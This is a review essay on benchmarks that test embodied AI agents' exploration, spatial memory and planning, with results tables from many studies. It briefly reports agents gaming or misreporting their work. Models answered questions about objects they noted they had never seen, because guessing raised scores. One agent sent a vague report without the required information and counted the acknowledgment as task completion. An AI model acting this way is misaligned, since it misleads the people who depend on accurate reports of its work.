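Hong and colleagues conclude that most failures come from poor choices of action rather than weak perception, but the averages show only that poor choices are a major cause. Over all 29 kinds of task, GPT-5 got about half of its answers wrong when it explored, and the planned route removed only about two fifths of those errors. The conclusion does hold for some tasks. When GPT-5 had to work out how to fit objects into containers, it scored 42.5% by exploring and 95% with the planned route. But when it had to judge whether three objects formed a particular shape, it scored 26% either way.

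Even two fifths may overstate the problem. GPT-4o planned the routes with a full description of each scene, so they could go straight to the view needed to answer the question. An agent that starts without this description cannot do so reliably. People also scored lower when they explored, at 75% compared with 83% with the planned route. They lost about seven points, while the models lost about 19. The difference of about 12 points is a better estimate of how far the models' exploration falls short of people's.

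People were also more likely to obtain at least one view that could tell competing answers apart or count against their first guess. They did so in 63% of their attempts, compared with 32% for Gemini 3.1 and 29% for GPT-5. The models often moved repeatedly in the same direction, collected similar views, and then answered with high confidence. A larger step limit wouldn't fix this. Hong and colleagues tried limits from five to 50 steps with Gemini 3.1, and its accuracy hardly improved beyond 20.

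A model can answer some questions correctly without exploring. One model, given only the questions and no pictures, answered 36.6% correctly on average across the ten task categories. In the counting category it scored 24.3%, slightly more than the 22.6% that Gemini 3.1 achieved by exploring. Readers can learn little about exploration from a score on questions like these unless the score for guessing is reported with it.

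### Do the newest models explore better than a random walk?

Models released since then have been tested with stronger controls on ActSpace-Bench, which *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced in November. The agent moves between real photographs of 72 indoor scenes. It starts from one photograph and can take up to 40 steps to gather what it needs to answer several questions. For comparison, each model also answers the questions using the photographs along a random 40-step walk, and using those along the shortest route that shows every object in the questions.

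In the first comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only slightly higher with its own exploration (74.0) than with the random walk (70.1), and GPT-6.1 Terra did better with the random walk. But the comparison favored the random walk, because a model that explored kept only its starting view and its eight latest photographs, while a model that answered from the random walk could see all the photographs at once. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the random walk with the same limit on memory.

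| Model | No images | Random walk, limited memory | Random walk, all images | Own exploration | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 74.0 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.1 | 43.2 | 61.8 | 68.7 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.6 | 46.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44.2 | 37.8 | 61.4 | 55.1 | 86.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 55.6 | 45.2 | 75.3 |
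| GPT-6 Luna | 40.9 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 40.3 | 67.5 |

With equal memory, the four strongest models beat the random walk by 12 to 26 points, so their exploration was purposeful. The first comparison didn't show this because the models had lost so many of the views they found. But GPT-6 Luna scored no higher after exploring than it did with no images.

Liu and colleagues also used a measure that avoids the effects of memory and reasoning. For each episode, they checked whether the agent had ever seen all the objects it needed, and compared the result with a random walk of the same length. All the models in the table except GPT-6 Luna did significantly better than the random walk, by up to 33.5 percentage points. Of the 17 open-weight and specialist models, 12 did significantly worse than the random walk, usually because they turned on the spot or went back and forth between a few views. This fits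 the low coverage that La Malfa and colleagues found in the open-weight models they tested.

The models still had trouble deciding when to stop. The Claude models stopped after a median of 11 to 17 steps, depending on the model, although more steps would have shown them more of the scene. The GPT models usually continued until they ran out of steps. GPT-6 Luna took a median of 38 steps but saw only 16 different views. Stopping too soon, as GPT-5.2 often did in *Theory of Space*, is therefore common but not universal.

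The way ActSpace-Bench awards points also affects the ranking. A model can decline to answer, but it gets no credit for declining a question that has an answer, so guessing improves its expected score. In 37% of its episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it had never seen one of the objects and answered anyway. GPT-6.1 Terra answered only 61% of the questions that had an answer, but about 87% of those responses were correct. Terra's total is lower partly because it declined the rest.

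Some evidence from a different kind of task suggests that choosing views matters for the newest models. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had models build structures from toy bricks and solve mechanical puzzles. On tasks where objects hid one another, fixing the camera lowered the average score from 58.3 to 37.8. But being free to look around didn't guarantee progress, since 22% of the unsolved attempts ended with the model looking around repeatedly.

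Given the views along the shortest route in ActSpace-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher than people who saw the same views and scored 82.5. These models therefore had little trouble with the questions when they had good views, unlike the models that took the image version of *Theory of Space* nine months earlier. The two tests use different pictures and questions, so comparing them doesn't measure progress. When the models explored for themselves, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 12 points lower than with the shortest route, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21 points lower. Because both models could answer well from good views, these gaps reflect difficulty with exploring more than with the questions. They include what the models failed to find, what they found and then lost from memory, and the unavoidable disadvantage of not knowing where to look.

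## Can a benchmark measure what an agent remembers about a space?

In ActSpace-Bench, where models could keep only a few of their photographs, several explored a building well but still lost what they had found.

"Spatial memory" can mean at least three abilities, and a single score often mixes them. Suppose an agent sees a book on a bed, later sees it on a desk, and is then told to fetch it. The agent has to remember what it saw, update the book's location from the bed to the desk, and use that memory to walk to the desk. If it comes back without the book, the failed episode doesn't show which ability was missing.

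Memory is also different from context, which is the input a model has at the moment. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that catalogs 82 benchmarks, defines memory as a state that comes from earlier experience, persists, and affects what the agent does later. A language model with its entire history in context doesn't need to store anything, but it still has to find the line about the book and notice that a later line overrides it.

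### Reading a trained network's memory

By the early 2020s, neural networks with no mapping program were reaching almost every goal in PointNav, but it was unclear how. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether such networks build maps anyway. They trained agents without cameras, rewarding them for progress toward the goal, not for mapping. At each step, the network received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, so it could learn about a wall only by bumping into it. Its memory was a list of numbers that started empty in each episode and changed at every step.

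The blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings, about as often as an agent with a depth camera (94.0%). Their routes were less direct, with an SPL of 0.63 against 0.83, and they could take up to 2,000 steps. They depended almost completely on memory. They hardly ever succeeded with only the latest observation, and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about the last 1,000 steps, or 89 m of walking.

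To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent walk from the start to the goal, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which made the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts and reached an SPL of 0.85. An agent that started with an empty memory instead scored about 0.72, so the copied memory accounts for an estimated 0.13 of the score. The copied memory worked equally well for the trip back from the goal to the start, which suggests that it held more than a list of turns.

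They also trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the numbers in the agent's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the drawn and true free space overlap by the total area that either covers. The score averaged 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network that had followed the same path. The comparison is necessary because a decoder can guess part of a plan from how buildings usually look. When the agent had followed one wall, for example, the decoder tended to add a parallel wall, as in a corridor. A second decoder recovered the agent's past positions, but less accurately for detours, so the agent had kept mainly what it needed to reach the goal.

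The same method found no convincing maps in agents with a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that a camera allows easier solutions, so the network doesn't need to learn to map. A high PointNav score is therefore not evidence of a map. Decoding shows that the memory contains information, but only the transplant showed that an agent could use it. Both methods require access to the network's internal numbers, which outside researchers don't have for models such as GPT-5.2.

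### Asking a model to write down its map

With a language model, researchers can simply ask. In *Theory of Space*, the benchmark of generated three-room layouts, Zhang and colleagues had the model write two maps after every step. The global map contains every object seen so far, with the starting point as its origin. The local map contains only what is in view. They score the positions on a map as

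Position accuracy = (K ÷ N) × e^(−RMSE ÷ L)

N is the number of objects, K is the number on the model's map, RMSE is the typical error in their positions, and L is the objects' typical distance from the origin. A map with nine of the 12 objects and a typical error half of L would score 0.75 × 0.61, or about 0.45.

Comparing the maps with the true layout at each step shows where errors arise. Perception is the accuracy of the local map for objects seen for the first time at that step. Self-tracking is how accurately the model places itself. Stability is the share of checks in which an object's place on the global map was no less accurate than one step earlier. The table gives the position scores, out of 100.

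| Measure | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 72.4 | 68.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Self-tracking | 64.7 | 73.9 | 86.7 | 85.2 |
| Stability | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Final global map | 42.0 | 62.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

The models had much more trouble with the direction an object faces. With images, GPT-5.2 got the direction right for 33.5% of newly seen objects and Gemini 3 Pro for 43.8%. Guessing among the four directions would give 25%. With text, both models were right almost every time.

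Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often see an object correctly and later overwrite its position with a wrong one. This fits GPT-5.2, whose score fell from 72.4 for new objects to 42.0 for its final map, better than Gemini 3 Pro, which lost only six points. Even GPT-5.2's drop doesn't reflect memory loss alone, because objects missing from the map also lower the final score. The stability measure also counts any slip, however small, and a model that rewrites its map at every step will make small slips. With text, both models scored only 68 for stability but still finished with fairly accurate maps.

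An agent should also remember where it hasn't looked. The models received an empty floor plan with marked points and had to pick out the ones they had not yet seen. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.2 with images and GPT-5.2 scored 53.7. GPT-5.2's lower score may help explain why it so often stopped exploring too soon.

Both models answered about 95% of the questions correctly, with images and with text, when they received the true map first. The map format therefore contains the information needed to answer the questions, and the models can read it. Most of their errors came from building the map.

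### What happens when objects move

Revision needs a separate test, because a model that can accurately map an unchanging room may still be unable to correct its map when the room changes. After a model had finished exploring, Zhang and colleagues secretly moved or turned four of the 12 objects. The model kept the record of its first exploration, explored again, and reported which objects had changed.

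With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both found nearly every change, scoring at least 97.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false reports. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0 for moved objects and 14.3 for turned ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5 and 23.9. GPT-5.2 also continued for an average of six steps after it had seen the last changed object.

Zhang and colleagues call a model's tendency to stick to its outdated map belief inertia. For turned objects, they measure it as the share for which the model gives the same direction as before. With images, this was 68.9% for GPT-5.2 and 51.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 5.5% and 7.9% with text. For moved objects, the measure is

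Inertia = cos θ × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the model's old and new answers, and σ is its typical error for objects that stayed where they were. θ is the angle at the object's true new position between the directions to the old and new answers. The average is about 0 if the errors in the new answers point in random directions, and positive if they point back toward the old place.

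Suppose a lamp moves six squares east, the model had its old position right, and σ is two squares. If the model moves its estimate only one square east, its error points back to the old position, so cos θ is 1, d is 1, and the inertia is 0.88. If it moves its estimate five squares east, the remaining error still points back, but d is 5 and the inertia is 0.04. With images, GPT-5.2 had an average inertia of 0.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.14.

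The 68.9% figure is more striking but is weaker evidence about memory, because GPT-5.2 could seldom identify which way an object faced even when first shown it. A model that answered "north" for every object would have an inertia of 100% without remembering anything. The results for moved objects are stronger evidence, because GPT-5.2 could usually identify where objects were, yet its answers were still biased toward the old location.

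### Does a model use the map it writes?

A model might answer questions directly from its history and produce a map only when asked. Errors in the map would then be weak evidence about errors in its behavior. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the models write out the map before answering, which made their answers slightly worse. They infer that a model's internal picture is richer than the map it writes. Another possible explanation is that the models made mistakes in the map and then relied on them. Either way, the written map isn't an exact copy of what the model normally uses.

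A model still tended to answer more questions correctly in scenes where it drew a more accurate map. With images, the correlation was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro. With text, it was 0.42 and 0.47. Squaring these values gives the share of the variation in answers that is associated with map accuracy, about 32% to 42% with images and 17% to 22% with text. Some of this association may arise only because difficult scenes lower both scores.

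A more convincing test changes the map and checks whether the answers change too. In *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this with maps they supplied to the model. Each map was a scene graph, a record of the rooms on a route, the objects in them and how the objects were placed. The researchers trained a vision-language model to answer questions about routes through two to seven rooms. The model saw no pictures when it answered, so every fact about the route had to come from the graph that served as its memory. It received the graph as text, as numbers from a separate network that encodes graphs, or as both. The researchers then replaced the graph with one from a different route.

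When the model had both the text and the encoded graph, replacing the graph changed 12 of its 800 answers. Repeating the test without replacing anything changed 9 to 12, so the model was not using the graph. Replacing the text lowered its accuracy by 16.4 points. When the encoded graph was the only memory, with a separate input for each room and object, replacing it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on questions about the order of events and the number of rooms. The model could therefore use the graph, but didn't when the text was easier to use.

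Garg and colleagues distinguish a memory's quality (whether it contains the facts), access (whether the facts reach the model) and dependence (whether the answers change when the facts do). Their experiment covers one fairly small model, and it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 ignores the maps it writes. For *Theory of Space*, the equivalent test would be to move one object on the model's own map and see whether its answers change to match. Until that test is run, the written maps are better evidence of where errors start than of what the model relies on when it acts.

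### Mazes that reward a good memory

A third approach is to build a task that an agent can't do well without memory, but this is harder than it sounds. The model that Garg and colleagues trained answered 64.8% of their questions correctly with no memory. Random guessing would have given 33%, so training had presumably taught the model which answers were likely.

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced the Memory Maze, a benchmark designed to separate memory from other abilities. Every maze is randomly generated, so an agent can't have learned its layout in training. The agent must repeatedly go to one of several objects. An agent with a perfect memory would explore once and then take the shortest route to each object, so remembering the maze saves time on every later trip. In 2022, trained agents did well in small mazes but worse than people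 in large ones. In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024), the agent R2I, trained for 400 million steps, did better than people in mazes of 9 × 9, 11 × 11 and 13 × 13 squares, but not in the largest, 15 × 15.

A small change in the rules can remove the need for memory. *ForagerSim* (Musil, Kotík and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the 15 × 15 maze layout but let agents collect the objects in any order, and agents without memory solved it easily. The original task was hard because agents had to return to a particular object, not because of the maze.

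Musil and colleagues therefore added a task based on an experiment with rats. The agent starts beside a "home" well. A randomly chosen well elsewhere becomes active and gives a reward when the agent waits next to it. The home well then becomes active, and the task keeps alternating between random wells and home. A signal points the agent toward each random well but never toward home. Without a map, the agent has to search for home instead of going straight back.

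The agents sense the world through 19 distance readings that come with object labels, which keeps recognition from affecting the results. Across eight test worlds, trained agents did surprisingly well in simple layouts but fell behind a human player in larger or more complicated ones. In the object search, a conventional robot program that builds an explicit map did well in complicated layouts. Musil and colleagues conclude that the trained agents' weakness is reasoning with a map. The mapping program's performance is consistent with this, since it shows that those layouts could be handled well. But that comparison covered the object search and not the well task, and the human results come from a single player.

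### Finding an old fact and updating it

Another way to isolate memory is to give the agent a finished history, so its skill at exploring can't affect the result. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, began by inspecting 100 failed attempts at household tasks by two models. They traced 91 failures to memory. Most often, the model had forgotten a visual detail (35) or hadn't taken into account the outcome of an earlier action (31).

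They then built 2,554 episodes in simulated homes. In each one, the agent receives a record of earlier events, most of them irrelevant, and a new task to carry out. The table gives success rates in percent for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 16 models, and for GPT-5.4-mini with and without TeleMem, a program that stores and retrieves memories for the model.

| What the agent must remember | Example | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini with TeleMem |
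|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where an object was | A laptop was on the coffee table | 67.0 | 55.1 | 49.9 |
| Where an object is after a change | A book went from the bed to a box to the desk | 53.9 | 25.8 | 72.0 |
| What a failed action revealed | The top drawer is locked | 60.5 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| A rule learned from corrections | Knives and spoons go in the drawer, so forks do too | 75.4 | 41.4 | 25.1 |
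| Average | | 64.2 | 35.3 | 37.8 |

Both models did worse with objects that had changed than with objects that had stayed put, so updating a memory was harder for them than retaining one. These abilities are separate enough that TeleMem nearly tripled GPT-5.4-mini's success with changed objects while making the model even worse at avoiding locked drawers. Neither effect is visible in the average, which rose by only 2.5 points.

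The first row tests visual memory less than its example suggests, because the models received the history as text, with only the latest image, to save space. Liang and colleagues also tried adding as many earlier images as would fit, on 800 episodes. This gave GPT-5.4-mini about five times as much material, but its success rate fell from 36.6% to 26.2%. In a separate analysis of 400 of the model's failures, 61.3% began when it acted on something that its own history contradicted.

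*REM* (Thompson, Garcia-Lopez and Bisk, 2025) found that models became unreliable at tracking and counting objects across several views, at levels of complexity that people handle easily. Jacob Thompson's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering* (2026), then separated two kinds of question. Some questions, such as what color a parked bicycle was, only require selecting the right moment from the past. Others, such as where the bicycle is after several people have moved it, require propagation, which means carrying each change forward to work out the current state.

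Thompson's benchmark, Campus-Bench, includes both kinds of question about the same three histories, each lasting several hours and covering a university campus. The length of the history therefore can't explain a difference in scores between the two kinds. A leading model did well on selection but very poorly on propagation. When the same model had to build an organized memory step by step, it improved greatly on propagation and remained competitive on selection. So it could make the updates when a procedure required them, but did not reliably make them on its own. Thompson adds that prominent tests of this sort mostly require only selection from a single image, so a rising score on them is poor evidence that models have got better at tracking change.

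### Should an agent store words, pictures or maps?

A memory score also depends on the form in which the agent's experience is stored. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several forms on MeMoREval, a set of 53 tasks in a simulated office, photography studio, home and clinic. A robot first goes through a fixed series of events while a program stores what it observes. Later, the agent receives a request, such as to fetch the orange mug. It gets no new observations and must submit its whole plan in advance, so it can't make up for a poor memory by searching again.

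Two controls show that these tasks really do need memory. With none, the agent solved three of the 53. With a written list of the relevant facts, it solved all of them. Between these limits, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the following success rates:

- Text records of detected objects and events, without colors: 39%
- The same records with written descriptions of the camera images: 56% to 60%, depending on their length
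- The records with the images themselves: 70%
- The records with the images and scene graphs: 75%

A description has to leave out some details before anyone knows what the request will be. If it omits a mug's color, the agent can't recover the color by reasoning, whereas an image would preserve it. This advantage depends on the model, however, since GLM 5.3 Flash did no better with images than with the longest descriptions.

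Extra images helped in this benchmark but hurt GPT-5.4-mini in EmbodiedMemory-Bench. The models differ, but so does the way they received the images. Wang and colleagues let the agent look up particular images after it read the request, while Liang and colleagues put as many as possible into the context at once. Storing more is useful only if the agent can find what it needs. When the program that wrote the memory also chose which images to keep, it kept 8% to 55% of them, depending on the memory system, and success fell in every case.

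### Tests from human psychology

Psychologists have been distinguishing kinds of memory failure for well over a century. In *eMEM*, Rasheed and Kabtoul (2026) adapted eight of their tests for robots. They recorded tours of 20 simulated houses and gave each memory program the same recordings. A language model then used the program's search tools to answer a total of 988 questions.

One test is based on a well-known error in human memory. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. In the robot version, the agent tours a kitchen with a sink, a fridge and a kettle, then has to say whether there was also a microwave. The memory program eMEM, which Rasheed and Kabtoul built themselves, scored 86.7 out of 100 on this test. It scored 71.7 when the agent had to remember which of two similar houses contained an object, and 69.4 when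 it had to answer questions about one house after touring another.

The largest test measures forgetting over simulated delays of an hour to a year. Half of its questions are about objects that were never in the house, because an agent that always answered "yes" would otherwise get a perfect score. The agent recognized nearly everything it had seen, whatever the delay, and wrongly said "yes" to about 15.5% of the absent objects. This consistency is less impressive than it would be in a person, because stored records don't fade with time. The delay matters only if the program discards something when it compresses old memories. The test supplies 480 of the 988 questions and raises the overall score to 80.8, compared with 76.0 if all eight tests counted equally.

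On a smaller set of questions, eMEM averaged 80.7, compared with 72.6 for a simpler log of events and 61.6 for a plain text search, all using the same language model. The log was better at identifying whether objects appeared early, in the middle or late in a series of tours, scoring 84.6 to eMEM's 69.2, but this was a difference of only two answers out of 13.

eMEM's lowest score on the full set, 63.8, came from questions about the agent's current location, such as "Is there a chair here?" Rasheed and Kabtoul attribute it mainly to the language model, which called a suitable search tool for only 30% of these questions, and not to gaps in what the program had stored.

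## Can a benchmark measure planning when the agent sees only part of the world?

An agent can have all the relevant facts in memory and still plan badly, but a failed task is weak evidence that this happened. Suppose a robot has to serve toast on a clean plate but serves it on a dirty one. It gets the same score whether it never planned to wash the plate, mistook the dirty plate for a clean one, noticed the dirt but forgot it while fetching a sponge, or tried to wash the plate and fumbled with the faucet.

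When information is hidden, the outcome is an even poorer guide to how well the agent planned. In the earlier search for a chair, the probability that the chair was in the study was 0.83 after one look into the kitchen. Heading for the study was then a good decision, even if the chair turned out to be behind the kitchen table. A fair test of planning would judge each decision by what the agent could have known at the time.

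A plan also needs branches when part of the world is hidden. Suppose an agent has to drink coffee from a mug, wash the mug and put it away. The mug may be clean or dirty, it may be empty or full, and the sink may be clear or cluttered. Each of these eight possible starting situations may call for different steps. The agent can prepare for all of them, or start with a provisional plan and revise it as it sees more. Either way, it has to decide when looking is worth the time.

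Comparing scores on different kinds of tasks doesn't separate planning from the other abilities very well. Gao and colleagues tested 15 models on the SpatialWorld tasks, which run in eight simulators. The best model, GPT-5, completed 17.4% of them. The models averaged 50.2% on tasks that involved only handling objects, but 4.2% on tasks that also involved moving around. This gap is weak evidence that the models could plan but not find their way, because most of their successes were on short jobs such as turning on a device, and most of the travel tasks take place outdoors in simulated cities. GPT-5 also scored higher on the combined tasks (12.1%) than any model did on tasks that involved only navigation (8.6%), so the groups must differ in more than the skills they require.

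Gao and colleagues also report efficiency, which is the number of steps a person needed divided by the number the agent took. It covers only the tasks that each model solved, so a model that solves only easy tasks can look like the better planner. On the physical tasks, GLM-4.6V had an efficiency of 0.84 and a success rate of 2.7%, while GPT-5 had an efficiency of 0.59 and a success rate of 14.4%. To find out why agents fail, researchers have to change one thing about a task while keeping the rest the same, or test the parts of the task separately.

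### Changing what an agent learns from a failed action

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) removes most reasons for failure other than poor planning. Its 108 tasks take place in simulated kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms. A Find command puts the agent in front of any object it names, and the software chooses a drawer or cabinet with enough room. The agent doesn't have to navigate or grasp anything, so its main job is to choose the next step.

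At each turn, the model writes a plan for the rest of the task, but the software carries out only the first step. The model then receives pictures from before and after that step, its previous plan, and a list of its past actions marked as successes or failures. In the coffee task, for example, a plan fixed at the start would have failed. The agent first plans to put the mug in the coffee machine, then sees that the mug is dirty and adds steps to wash it, then sees that the sink is full and adds steps to clear it.

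Tupini and colleagues varied the feedback to see what the models had been missing. In one condition, the list didn't show which actions had worked. In another, it showed which actions had failed and why, such as that the mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it. They also ran the test without pictures. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Pictures, no feedback | Pictures, success or failure | Pictures, reasons for failure | No pictures, success or failure | No pictures, reasons for failure |
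|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 4.2 | 8.6 |

GPT-4o gained almost 18 points when error messages gave reasons, so it could often repair a plan once it knew what was wrong. Tupini and colleagues write that detailed feedback helped every model, but Kimi K2.5 scored 2.4 points lower with it, a difference of fewer than three tasks. Qwen3-VL did better with reasons and no pictures than with pictures and no reasons. If a benchmark returns detailed error messages, a good score may therefore show only that the agent can follow them.

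Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in the standard condition, at 76.5%, and still completed 36.1% of the tasks when it was given no pictures. It presumably tried the usual steps and then tried something else when one failed. About a third of the tasks therefore required little or no visual information.

Varying the feedback can't by itself isolate whether a gain comes from better perception, memory or planning, although Microsoft suggests in its *AsgardBench* announcement that it can. The message about the mug reveals that the mug isn't in the sink and repeats a rule from the agent's instructions. An agent that improves after reading it may previously have misjudged the picture or forgotten the rule.

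The simulator shows a held object floating at the bottom of the picture, so Tupini and colleagues drew a translucent hand around it. Without the hand, GLM-4.6V's success rate fell from 30.6% to 15.7%. About half of its score on a planning test therefore depended on a cue that helped it recognize what it was holding.

The models received only the two latest pictures, so they also wrote notes to themselves. Removing the notes lowered Kimi K2.5's score from 68.8% to 61.1% but raised GPT-4o's from 23.4% to 29.9%. These differences amount to seven or eight tasks, and Tupini and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from them.

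AsgardBench tests only part of planning under partial observability. The objects that matter for a task start on visible surfaces, and the Find command locates anything the agent names. The agent has to revise its plan when it sees something unexpected, but it seldom has to plan where to look.

### Testing each skill beside the whole task

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests component skills alongside the tasks that require them. Its benchmark, NativeEmbodied, has 1,085 test cases in simulated rooms. Models usually control their own movement, with commands such as "move ahead 0.8 m" or "rotate left 30°". The last three rows of the table are whole tasks and the rest are component skills, all scored out of 100.

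| Test | What the agent must do | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Describe the visible objects and where they are | 84.0 | 79.6 | 74.8 |
| Alignment | Turn the camera until a nearby object is centered | 64.2 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| Navigation | Get within 1 m of an object that starts in view | 63.2 | 53.5 | 27.8 |
| Planning | Put an object in a given place, with software handling the movement | 72.5 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
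| Interaction | Put an object in a given place, without that help | 38.3 | 36.3 | 30.0 |
| Search | Find an object, approach it and center it | 34.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Exploration | Look around a room and answer questions about it | 52.4 | 37.9 | 37.9 |

Planning and Interaction use the same kind of errand, but o3 succeeded almost twice as often when software handled the movement. Claude 4 Sonnet was nearly as good as Claude 4 Opus at planning but only about half as good at navigation. An overall score for the errand would not have shown this difference.

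However, component scores don't reliably predict performance on a whole task. Search requires an agent to approach an object and center it. If success at one didn't affect success at the other, multiplying o3's navigation and alignment scores would give about 41%, without accounting for failures to find the object. Its actual score was 34.6%, which is reasonably close. For Claude 4 Opus, the same calculation gives 21%, but it succeeded in only 4.6% of searches. It may have rarely found the object, or performed each skill worse when it had to combine them.

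Peng and colleagues therefore also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet help with one skill at a time during the whole tasks. The help was a correct description of the objects in view, a command to center any visible object, a command to jump to any visible object, or a list of subtasks. The subtasks and the jump command clearly helped in Exploration and Interaction. In Search, the centering command helped most and the subtasks helped little. These results are better evidence of what limits performance on the whole tasks than the separate skill scores are, but they come from one model that was already old when the paper appeared.

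The correct descriptions made little difference, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the models' perception was good enough. AsgardBench suggests otherwise, but it tests a different kind of perception. The descriptions covered the objects and their locations, while AsgardBench requires a model to notice whether a plate is dirty or whether the agent is holding a mug, which a model can get wrong even if it is good at naming objects.

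Sharper images don't necessarily solve this problem. Gao and colleagues found that image resolution had little effect on success in SpatialWorld. In *EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test of multi-stage tasks, GPT-6 Sol scored 55.0% with the smallest images and 54.4% with the largest.

### Adding a map to the same task

Ji and colleagues built their benchmark to score planning, so software handles the agent's movement. The agent can draw a box around something it sees, and a tool moves the agent there. Another tool, Go To, takes it to a named place or to coordinates. The 307 tasks cover 11 indoor and outdoor scenes, and an agent can make up to 100 decisions per task. Many tasks depend on scripted characters. For instance, one character might give the agent a list of things to inspect, and another might wait for its report.

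Gemini 4 Argon did best of the 12 models tested in November 2026, completing 67.4% of the tasks. To measure the effect of the hidden layout, Ji and colleagues repeated the test with a full map of each scene and its important places. Not knowing the layout turned out to be a major obstacle for GPT-6 Sol. With the map, its success rate rose from 52.8% to 73.0%, and it needed an average of 35 decisions instead of 54. The smaller model GPT-6 Luna improved only from 14.0% to 19.2%.

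GPT-6 Sol's 20-point gain with a map reflects more than planning, because the map saves the agent from searching for places, remembering them and working out how they fit together. Movement still matters, since the model's success rate fell by 15 points when Ji and colleagues disabled the Go To tool and supplied coordinates for navigation instead.

GPT-6 Astra reviewed all 100 of Gemini 4 Argon's failed attempts and attributed 63 of them to an earlier error that the agent never corrected. In one failed task, the agent never obtained the inspection requirements. It sent a vague report anyway and took the recipient's acknowledgment as proof that it had finished. The review shows that small mistakes often ruin the rest of a long task, but it doesn't identify what kind of mistake came first. The agent could have missed the requirements because it planned badly, forgot them or spoke to the wrong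 person.

### Full access to the simulator

The Embodied First Exam, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2026, makes a larger-scale comparison of the same robot tasks with and without hidden information. Each task has the same starting scene, success rule and time limit in every setting.

| | Privileged | Standard | Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | The full state of the simulator | Color and depth images, joint readings | Same as Standard |
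| Starting over | Without limit | Usually never; 3 to 50 times in some groups of tasks | Same as Standard |
| While the agent thinks | The simulation waits | The simulation waits | The simulation continues |
| What the program grades | Usually a recording of actions, replayed from the start | The live attempt | The live attempt |

Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on 456 hard tasks, leaving out tasks they judged easy and ones that a weaker model had solved. Of these tasks, 391 have both a Privileged version, which gives the agent full access, and a Standard version, which limits it to the robot's sensors. GPT-6 Astra solved 303 of the 391 (77%) with full access and 116 (30%) through the sensors. Only four of those 116 were tasks it had failed with full access. The other agents also scored lower through the sensors, with Kimi 3.1 Pro, for instance, falling from 38% to 9%.

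Claude Opus 5.5's attempts at one task show how much difference the Privileged setting makes. A robot had to carry three sheets of plywood from a garden into a corridor. With full access, the agent wrote separate programs for grasping, opening the door and carrying. It tested each in its own copy of the simulator, where it could start over after a fall, and passed after 72 minutes. In the Standard setting, where it could not start over, it picked up two sheets and drove the robot backwards and sideways with a single command. It didn't check the camera while the robot was moving. The robot hit a curb, whose exact location the agent didn't know, and tipped over.

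### Positions and second chances

To separate these differences, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one advantage at a time. The first was a command that returns the exact position, orientation, size and speed of every object. The second was unlimited resets, which let the agent save the state of the simulation and return to it later. The table gives success rates on the same 391 tasks.

| | Usual limit on resets | Unlimited resets |
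|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% | 53% |
| Sensors and exact object states | 45% | 68% |

The starting figure is 28% rather than 30% because these runs used each task's default version, which for 50 of the 391 tasks is the harder Realtime version. The 30% figure is based on the Standard version of every task. Both figures use the same attempts at the other 341 tasks, so running those 50 in real time led to about six fewer successes.

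Exact object states added 17 points without unlimited resets and 15 points with them. Unlimited resets added 25 points without exact object states and 23 points with them. The two advantages therefore seem to have helped largely independently, and together they closed all but nine points of the gap to the 77% in the Privileged setting. The remaining nine may come from other advantages of that setting, such as being able to advance the simulation one small step at a time or use ready-made motion-planning routines.

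Resets let the agent start again from the beginning, or save its progress just before a difficult step and repeat only that step. Only 14% of its successes with resets alone came in the first episode, while 66% came in an episode that began from a saved state.

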